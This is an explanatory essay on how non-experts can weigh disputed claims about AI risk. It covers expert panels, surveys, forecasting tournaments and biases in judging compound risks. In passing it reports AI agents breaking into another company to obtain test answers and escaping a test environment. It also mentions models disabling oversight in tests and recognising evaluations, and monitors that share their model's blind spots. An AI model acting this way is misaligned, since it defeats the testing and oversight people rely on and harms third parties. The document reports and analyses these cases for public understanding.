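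| Who appoints? | Governments nominate authors and the IPCC's leaders choose | Britain chose the chair, who chooses the writers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who can veto? | Governments, over the summary | The chair | No government or UN office |
| Is dissent printed? | The text must reflect real controversies, and review comments are public | Yes, if an adviser asks | The July report gave only a "broad consensus" |
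| Are errors corrected? | Under a formal protocol | In new editions | In updated versions of the brief, with old ones listed |

Who has the power to veto often reveals more about a report's independence than who funded it, though people tend to ask about money first. Donors may have no say over a report they paid for, while Anthropic could withhold METR's best evidence from the public. A veto over evidence is also easier to overlook than one over conclusions, because the published conclusion may still be critical.

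The UN panel is weakest on dissent. It is also weak on disclosure, according to *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). The July report named its donors but did not disclose the amounts, the conditions or individual members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend itemised public declarations for the UN panel and rules on when members must step aside. They say the missing details are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

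### The critics' case and the replies

One objection is that people from the industry help to judge it. Oweke counts four UN panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face all reviewed the Safety Report. The usual reply is that these people know things about AI that outsiders don't, and that reviewers can only suggest changes. Four members out of 40 also can't outvote the rest. But without published rules, nobody outside the panel knows how many objections it takes to remove a sentence from a "broad consensus".

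Other critics worry about donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the UN panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Its early donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype and invested early in Anthropic. It is hard to say whether such ties would favor strict rules, because a donor who fears catastrophe may want them, while an investor in Anthropic could lose money because of them.

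Donors can also affect an assessment without contacting its authors. Foundations that worry about catastrophe fund research on it, which assessors can then review. A danger that no foundation cares about may get a shorter chapter simply because fewer studies of it exist. Industry has a similar influence on a larger scale. Oweke notes that companies fund much AI research and that this favours commercial applications over the study of AI's effects on society.

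In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the September brief treated a company's failure as a mystery about its model. They object to language that gives agents human motives, such as the claim that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". In their view, OpenAI's system did what the company had built it to do, and existing liability law is enough reason to act.

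The panel's own publications contain most of its reply. In its press release, the panel calls neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the break-in, and in the brief it attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". It also discusses liability there, though it points out that courts would struggle to establish cause and to deal with losses too large for one company to pay. The critics are right that the brief gives more attention to the agents than to the managers. But they go too far in saying that the case involved no misalignment, because careless managers and misaligned agents can both be part of the explanation. The panel uses "misalignment" to mean goals that conflict with what people intended, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to break into another company.

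In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) finds a similar bias in the July report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who set their goals. Salvaggio thinks this wording reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk. But his own comparison shows that the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed. He also quotes a passage in which the panel calls design and deployment decisions the main causes of harm.

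Government influence is harder to rule out. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the panel's secretariat, although Oweke says that governments hadn't wanted to give it that role. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy goals, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

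Officials have nonetheless used the panel's work to support their own messages. In the press release for the July report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the head of the UN technology office called the realities the report described "independently verified", but the panel had reviewed existing research, not verified it. In the same release, the Secretary-General urged leaders to act "without delay", although the panel itself is not supposed to recommend policies.

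The critics also have interests, which they disclose. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and her laboratory receives money from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published all three critical articles, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Tucker and colleagues question that network's support for the panel. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, and readers can check most of the arguments against the panel's own documents.

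### False balance

Journalists and assessment authors who want to be fair can create *false balance* by giving a marginal view as much space as a well-supported one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it. Scientists were much less divided than that, so a regular reader would have got the wrong idea of the science even though each article looked fair.

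False balance is hard to judge in AI coverage because some questions have a well-supported answer and others don't. An article about whether AI agents ever violate their instructions shouldn't give equal space to someone who says they never do, because there are documented cases. But AI researchers disagreed enormously about the probability of human extinction in the 2023 survey that Kauk used, so quoting one researcher who says 1% and another who says 30% is not false balance. It would be false balance to give half the article to the view that extinction within two years is nearly certain.

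Authors who try too hard to avoid false balance can leave out a serious minority and make experts seem more united than they are. The UN panel's "broad consensus" carries this risk. On extinction, its September brief does mention both sides, saying that some experts find such outcomes plausible and others dismiss them as highly unlikely. That is accurate, but it doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view.

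Survey figures would help, but the number of experts who hold a view doesn't measure the evidence for it, since a hundred researchers may all rely on the same two experiments. Authors can address this by reporting both how many experts hold each view and what evidence supports it. Organisers who prepare briefing materials for citizens' assemblies face the same choice, usually with far fewer pages.

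## How a non-expert can judge experts who disagree

Even a balanced report on AI risk leaves its reader to decide what to make of experts who contradict each other. Evan Hubinger and the researchers who dismiss his fears can't both be right, and most people can't check the reasoning on either side. Long before chatbots existed, philosophers were asking what someone in this position can sensibly do.

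### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think somebody else has that evidence. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how a particular number in the paper was calculated. If physicists have to take each other's word, a layperson who insists on checking everything will end up with cruder beliefs.

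Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, though many people dislike this conclusion. A patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and then make her own diagnosis. The same would apply to someone who spends a weekend reading about AI risk. She would know much more than before, but she would still be worse than the researchers at spotting a flaw in an argument.

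He allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He also granted that his argument is little help when experts disagree. Unless the layperson can find a way to rank them, she must suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on some other basis. Experts disagree over whether AI could cause human extinction, so whether she can rank them matters a great deal for this question.

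### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought laypeople could do better than blind trust. He listed five kinds of evidence that might justify believing one expert over another: the arguments they present, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. All five are useful in ordinary life but have problems when applied to AI risk.

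A listener who can't judge technical claims can still notice whether the experts answer each other. Suppose a worried researcher points out that AI models have disabled oversight mechanisms in tests, and a sceptic replies that the testers had told those models to reach a goal "at all costs". The researcher would answer that objection by describing a test where models did the same without that instruction, but not by repeating her first point. Goldman thought that an expert who keeps rebutting an opponent, and whose own points go unrebutted, is more likely to have the greater expertise. He also warned that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching. Arguments about whether AI could cause human extinction are especially hard to judge this way because they concern systems that don't exist yet, so a practised speaker on either side can nearly always find something to say.

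### Credentials in the wrong subject

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed that fear, so a reader can't use the award to decide which of them to believe.

Their prize was also for building AI, not for forecasting its effects. Someone who designs car engines can't necessarily predict the number of road deaths in 2050, which also depends on drivers, laws and hospitals. Forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe likewise draws on computer security, economics, biology and politics, and no university offers a degree that combines them.

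Many AI experts haven't studied the arguments about catastrophe closely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the arguments may make experts more worried, or experts who are already worried may be more likely to learn about them.

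### Interests and self-selection

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He argues that if only one of two experts has a stake in the conclusion, as the drug companies did, and the experts don't differ in any other relevant way, it makes sense to trust the other.

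It is hard to find an AI expert with no stake in the debate. Company staff and donor-funded safety researchers both have one, and an academic who studies present harms may be competing with them for attention and grants. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was a more serious problem than one person's financial interest, because outsiders find it harder to see. For instance, researchers in a field may habitually overstate their results to attract funding.

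Safety research may also contain many worried people simply because worried people choose to go into it. If 100 of 1,000 computer science graduates expect AI to cause a disaster, and 50 of those 100 become safety researchers along with 45 of the other 900, then 53% of the new field's 95 members will expect disaster before they have done any research. The opposite can happen at AI companies, since people who think the technology is too dangerous may refuse to build it.

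Self-selection makes the share of worried people in a field weak evidence about the risk, though it doesn't make either group wrong. People who think a volcano is dangerous are more likely to study it, and they may well be right. It would be more informative to know how many people entered the field unworried and became worried because of what they found, or entered worried and became less so.

### When agreement adds evidence

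Two experts who agree are more convincing than one only if the second adds something. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 5% chance that a certain AI danger is real. The odds are 5 to 95, or 1/19. An expert then warns her that it is real. She judges that this expert would be three times as likely to give the warning if the danger were real as if it were not, so she multiplies the odds by 3:

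1/19 × 3 = 3/19, which is a probability of about 14%.

If a second expert reached the same conclusion independently and is equally reliable, she multiplies by 3 again:

1/19 × 3 × 3 = 9/19, or about 32%.

But if the second expert only repeats the first, he would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, so his warning multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at about 14%.

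Goldman proved that the weight of a second expert's agreement depends on how likely that expert is to agree with the first when the first is right, compared with when the first is wrong. A follower who agrees with his teacher 80% of the time in both cases adds no evidence, even though he sometimes disagrees. Agreement from someone who agrees 60% of the time when the teacher is right and 40% when the teacher is wrong multiplies the odds by 1.5, which would raise the probability in the example from 14% to about 19%.

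Experts can discuss a question with each other and still be independent in this sense. If an expert listens to a colleague's reasons, searches hard for a flaw and finds none, she has added evidence, because she might have found one.

Mistaking repetition for independent agreement can lead to large errors. Ten experts who all repeat the same source would leave the reader's estimate at 14%, while ten fully independent ones would put it above 99.9%. Real AI experts are somewhere in between. Many of those who fear extinction know each other and have read the same few books and papers, and many sceptics also share a small set of arguments. Nobody can measure how independent they are, and the multiplier of 3 is also a guess, because there is no record of AI extinctions to test warnings against. The calculation is still a useful reminder that a long list of signatures may not settle the matter.

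If the second expert is just as reliable as the first but says the danger is not real, the reader divides by 3 and returns to 5%.

### What experts say in surveys

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the source of the question Kauk later put to 241 AI models. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conference proceedings, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked random subsets of the group differently worded questions about catastrophe.

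In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller but more demanding study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to persuade each other.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
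|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

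The researchers' two answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median answer from those asked about losing control was twice as high as the median from those asked about AI advances in general. Wording had an even larger effect on their forecasts of when AI would outperform people. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to 2116. Like members of the public, researchers seem to make up a number when a pollster asks for one.

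Sorting these researchers into optimists and pessimists is also misleading. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

The tournament had a selection problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of this movement try to do as much good as possible, and many have long considered AI one of the most serious dangers. The experts' higher estimates could therefore reflect greater knowledge, their social circles, or both.

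Both projects predate the AI agents of 2026. The Institute now runs a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the typical expert expected AI to be about as important by 2040 as electricity or the car, but expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. The panel extends beyond AI researchers, and the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff members of policy think tanks.

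The panel's greatest advantage is that it can return to the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) describes the first time the panel repeated a question from its opening round in 2025. Readers can evaluate how an expert changes an estimate as evidence arrives, even if nobody yet knows which estimate was right.

### Track records

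Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see whether the prediction was right. After enough correct predictions, people who know no astronomy have good reason to trust astronomers.

Nobody can have a record like that on human extinction. A forecaster who predicts every year that humanity will survive will be right until extinction happens, and then nobody will be left to check the forecast. Readers have to rely on forecasts of smaller events instead.

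The tournament's participants badly underestimated AI progress. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to AI test results that later occurred. Experts gave them about 25%, so they also underestimated progress, though by less. This weakens the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction to the extent that those estimates assumed AI would improve slowly. It doesn't show that the experts' higher estimates were right, because someone who predicts AI's abilities well may still be bad at predicting whether it will kill anyone.

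More forecasts can now be scored. In the late summer of 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard mathematical questions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, as Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. This counts against the forecasting record of panellists who had thought it unlikely to happen for decades.

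Forecasts can also test part of a larger argument. Some experts think that AI will speed up its own development so much that its abilities will grow explosively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports panellists' predictions about related developments in AI research, hiring and the value of technology companies. Within a few years, a non-expert can compare these predictions with what happened to see who understood this part of the argument best.

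### Two months of argument

Experts might disagree because they have never properly listened to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* tested this with 22 people in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants concerned about AI risk were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters.

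The project ran in April and May 2023. Participants read background material, exchanged arguments and looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Many spent dozens of hours on the project. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

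The final estimates differed by a factor of about 170. If each fully independent expert's testimony tripled a sceptic's odds, a sceptic who started at 0.12% would need to hear from about five such experts to end up slightly above 20%.

Participants focused on cruxes that events could settle by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 raised related worries, but escaping a test environment does not show that a system has all those abilities. The Institute calculated how much participants expected to change their estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer. It found that settling one of the best cruxes would narrow the roughly 20-percentage-point gap between the two sides by about one point.

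The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about what needs proving. Many sceptics thought extinction was extremely hard to bring about and that anyone predicting it needed extraordinary evidence, while many of the concerned thought creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody could show it was safe. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement didn't come from a lack of information or contact with opposing views, because the project had supplied plenty of both.

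The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and what form it would take.

The Institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so their estimates don't represent experts generally. The participants also debated in 2023, before AI agents could do much. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration". The result is reassuring for a layperson, because if weeks of argument didn't settle the question for these people, she probably hasn't missed one article that would settle it for her.

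### Anderson's public criteria

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more hopeful about ordinary citizens. She argued that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on most scientific questions. Her test has four parts:

- **Expertise.** A scientist who publishes research in the field counts for more than one from another field, and recognised leaders of the field count for most.
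- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Responsibility.** Trustworthy experts submit their work to other experts and respond to criticism, rather than repeating a claim after someone has refuted it.
- **Consensus.** Reviews of the research, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies show whether trustworthy experts agree.

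Anderson tried this on climate change, using only what a reader could find through the first few results of a web search. One review she found reported that 75% of the published papers it examined accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. A citizen can tell which view those papers support without knowing any atmospheric physics. A Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) covers her criteria in a chapter called "You're gonna have to trust somebody".

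Anderson's criteria can also expose bad behaviour in the argument over AI. A reader can check whether a critic has quoted Coxon accurately, or whether a company has let outsiders examine the test results it advertises. But the criteria can't create a consensus, and the surveys show that AI researchers don't have one on extinction. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree. With AI, this would mean adopting neither 20% nor 0.12% as one's own estimate, which is different from treating the risk as zero.

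Her test is more useful when applied to one claim at a time. "AI is an existential risk" combines several claims, and experts agree about some of them far more than others. A citizen doesn't need to suspend judgement on whether AI agents sometimes violate their instructions just because experts disagree about extinction.

Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use such criteria well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing experts in these ways won't reliably lead people to better-justified judgements. A determined reader can probably find a conflict of interest or a misleading quotation on any side of the AI debate, and may look harder for them on the side she dislikes.

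### When only experts can recognise an expert

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper difficulty in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, though not in reply to Anderson. Outsiders can judge a mechanic by whether the car starts, and they can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. They can't test particle physicists directly, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and their reactors work. A *cognitive island* is a subject with no such test and no link to a subject that has one, so people need expertise in it to recognise its experts. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and art.

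People can still learn from others on a cognitive island if their own judgement is already reasonably good. If it is bad, they will choose bad advisers, who will confirm their mistakes and make them more confident. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. Even a careful person who starts with the wrong assumptions can fall into one while sincerely checking her beliefs with the people she considers wisest. Opposing sides also can't settle their dispute by appointing a panel of experts, since they will disagree about who belongs on it.

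AI risk is only partly like this. Outsiders can understand tests of what AI can do, as Hugging Face found in July. The chance of extinction is much closer to an island. It is linked to testable subjects such as computer security and biology, but tests in those subjects don't settle the question. Nguyen calls such cases "cognitive swamps" and suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was one.

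Readers tend to think that the most perceptive experts are those who share their own view of extinction risk, whether worried or sceptical. They can then read for months and become steadily more certain of that view. One partial defence is to decide what makes an expert worth hearing before finding out what that expert concludes. A reader might choose people who have published on the subject, who have made forecasts that events have since tested, and who can describe their opponents' view in terms the opponents would accept. If everyone on her list agrees with her, she should suspect that her own view influenced how she made it.

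## Why risks with many variables are hard to judge

Even well-chosen experts find the danger from advanced AI hard to judge. It is a *many-variable risk*, one whose size depends on many factors that affect one another, such as what the systems can do, who controls them, how companies test them and what the law requires. People make some predictable mistakes when judging such risks, and these can make a danger seem too large or too small.

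### Twenty yes-or-no factors

Suppose an AI disaster depended on just 20 factors, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an agent has internet access and whether anyone reads its logs. An analyst who wanted to know how each factor affects every other would have 190 pairs to consider, and the factors could combine in over a million ways:

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

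At one minute per combination, without sleep, the analyst would need almost two years. Ten more factors would multiply the work by 1,024.

Most of those combinations matter only when factors *interact*, meaning that one factor's effect depends on another instead of adding a fixed amount of danger. Internet access adds little danger if an agent can only translate menus, but a lot if it is good at hacking. How much it adds in the second case may also depend on whether somebody is watching and can cut the connection in time.

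Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can handle at once by asking participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Such problems are hard to break into smaller ones because the effect of each variable depends on all the others. Participants became significantly slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than chance.

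A summary quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005) says these participants were academics used to interpreting this kind of data. Research on memory points to a similar limit. According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in mind while they work on something.

An expert can partly get around the limit by packing many facts into one item. "The agent is in a secure test environment" is a single idea for a security engineer, although it covers dozens of settings. If one of those settings is wrong, the engineer may miss it because they are no longer thinking about each one separately.

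The experiment raises more concern about quick judgements of AI policy than about careful ones, in which people can write things down and don't have to rely on a single graph. When the University of Queensland (2005) announced the results, it warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision. Arguments about AI contain many such simplifications. "Would a machine ever want to kill us?" and "Can't someone just switch it off?" are reasonable questions, but each reduces a risk with many variables to just one.

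### Chains and alternatives

Some events happen only if every step in a chain happens. Others happen if any one of several things does. People tend to overrate the first kind and underrate the second, as Bar-Hillel (1973) found in *On the subjective probability of compound events* by asking people to choose between gambles like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
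| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, returning the marble each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, returning the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven-in-a-row bet to the single draw, and the single draw to the at-least-once bet, choosing the worse bet both times. Anchoring is a likely explanation. People start from the 90% or 10% stated in the question and don't adjust far enough.

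A detailed story about an AI takeover comes true only if every step in it happens. If it has seven steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, every step will sound nearly certain, but the whole story has only a 48% chance of coming true. Adding a detail can make the story more convincing, but it can only make it less probable. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 may have made a similar mistake, since their median estimate was higher for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI in any way.

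Someone who knows about this error can easily overcorrect by treating the steps in a story as independent, which they rarely are. A sceptic could divide the takeover story into 20 steps, give each a 70% chance and multiply them to get a probability below 0.1%. But an AI system that has already copied itself and acquired money is much more likely to manage the next step than one that has done neither. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened.

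The opposite error concerns alternatives. Suppose there are ten independent routes to serious harm from AI over some period, and each has a 2% chance. One might be an attack with an engineered virus, and another an agent that disables a power grid. The chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

Someone who considers the routes to a disaster one at a time will find each unlikely and may conclude that there is little to worry about, even though the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster can be much higher. Small risks also add up over time. A danger with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in 50 years.

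The 18% figure assumes that the ten routes are independent. If all ten required the same breakthrough in AI, and that breakthrough made them all happen, the chance of at least one would still be only 2%. A long list of AI dangers is therefore less alarming if most of them depend on one assumption.

Much of the disagreement between the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration was about whether a catastrophe resembles a chain of events that must all happen or a set of alternatives, any of which would be enough. Many sceptics in effect treated extinction as the chain, while many of the concerned participants treated safety as the chain, because every precaution has to work every year. The tendency to overestimate the probability of a chain therefore doesn't favour either side. It would lead people to overestimate the danger if they imagined a step-by-step disaster,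 and to underestimate it if they imagined a step-by-step plan for preventing one.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often defend an AI system by listing its safeguards. One company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, have a second model monitor the first, and keep both on computers with no route to the internet. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases:

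0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several safeguards at once. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that knocks out all three. The chance of total failure is then the 2%, plus the original 0.1% in the other 98% of cases:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%.

A shared flaw that is present 2% of the time makes total failure about 21 times as likely. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same flaw would hardly help, since the chance of total failure would still be just over 2%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would roughly halve the chance of total failure.

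Several common causes could plausibly make an AI system's safeguards fail together. If the monitoring model was trained on much of the same text as the model it checks, a trick that fools one may fool both. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. If a model passed five safety tests but detected each one, all five results could be unreliable for the same reason. The common cause can also be human. A manager who is behind schedule for a product launch may shorten the testing, ignore the monitor's warnings and loosen the network restrictions in the same week.

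Dependence made the ten routes to harm less dangerous as a group, but it makes a set of safeguards less protective. An analyst who assumes that everything in a calculation is independent can therefore overestimate the danger from the routes and underestimate the chance that the safeguards fail together.

### Exponential growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to expect something that grows by multiplication to grow by roughly equal amounts. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some read that a country had 974 cases of a disease and that the number was growing by 26% a day. They guessed, without a calculator, how many cases there would be in 30 days. Their median guess was 15,000, while the correct answer is about a million.

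Other students read that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Their median guess of 256,000 was much better but still only a quarter of the right answer. Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites research that found the bias even among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

People can also misjudge growth that has already happened. In an experiment in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed nearly a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

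The length of the tasks AI can complete has also been growing exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. They measure length by how long a skilled person would need, and count a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. A year contains 3.3 periods of 3.6 months, so if the trend continues, the length will grow about tenfold in a year:

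2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

The best public models could complete tasks involving about 27 hours of work. That figure had recently risen by 13.5 hours in 3.6 months. Someone who expected equal gains from then on would predict 72 hours after one year and 117 after two. If the figure instead kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours after one year and 2,700 after two, which is more than a year of full-time work.

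The trend in METR's chart may not continue, and there are other reasons for caution about what it means. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completed 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. However, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend, it would catch up to today's estimates in about 18 months. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied.

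Most of METR's tasks also have answers that someone can check. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, its staff judged none of the results good enough to use.

A tenfold increase in task length isn't a tenfold increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rate at which task lengths double is probably the most reliable part of the evidence. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that this rate changed by less than 10% across different ways of treating uncertainty about how long people take. The task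 lengths themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Even specialists who know that growth is exponential find it hard to judge how much to correct their forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that AI would manage 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards reached an estimated 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a new guess of more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, closer to Cotra's January guess, though the comparison is rough because METR had introduced new and harder tasks in the meantime.

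### Missing branches

Engineers often break a complicated risk into parts with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Each cause can branch into causes of its own. The diagram also shows whether all the causes below a failure must occur to produce it or just one is enough.

A fault tree can only include causes that somebody thought of. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches, using trees of the reasons a car might fail to start. If a tree omits the battery, a careful reader should judge "all other problems" a much more likely explanation. In *Fault trees*, they reported that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out.

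They also found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but that people thought a branch was more important when it appeared as two separate branches. So the person who draws the tree can influence how people judge a risk without including anything false, and may do so by accident.

Suppose a company had drawn a fault tree in June 2026 for a test of an agent's hacking skills. It might have had branches for an agent that damages its test environment, an engineer who misreads the results and a thief who steals the model. It could easily have lacked a branch for an agent that breaks into another company to get the test answers. An executive who looked at the tree would have seen sensible precautions beside each branch and no sign that one was missing.

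The same problem affects public debate. A newspaper graphic that lists five ways AI could go wrong may lead readers to think the list is nearly complete. If the editor divided "misuse" into "terrorists" and "criminals" but left "loss of control" as a single item, readers would probably take misuse more seriously than if it had appeared once. The availability heuristic probably contributes to such errors, because it leads people to overrate dangers that come to mind easily and underrate those that don't.

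Omissions can also make a danger look larger than it is. A tree diagram of the ways people could lose control of AI may leave out ways they could regain it, such as a bank freezing the system's accounts. Sceptics can fairly complain about those missing branches, just as worried researchers complain about missing dangers.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

The calculations above all began with probabilities, such as 2% for each route to harm. For many AI dangers, nobody has a good way to choose that number, so the total can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. With ten routes, the total would be about 10% if each had a 1% chance and about a third if each had a 4% chance.

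In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) argues that experts too often treat every kind of incomplete knowledge as a risk they can measure. He distinguishes four conditions by how much people know about the possible outcomes and their likelihood, and AI has examples of each.

| Condition | Possible outcomes | Likelihoods | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Well understood | Well understood | False matches by a facial recognition system after extensive testing |
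| Uncertainty | Well understood | No firm basis for a number | Human extinction after a loss of control |
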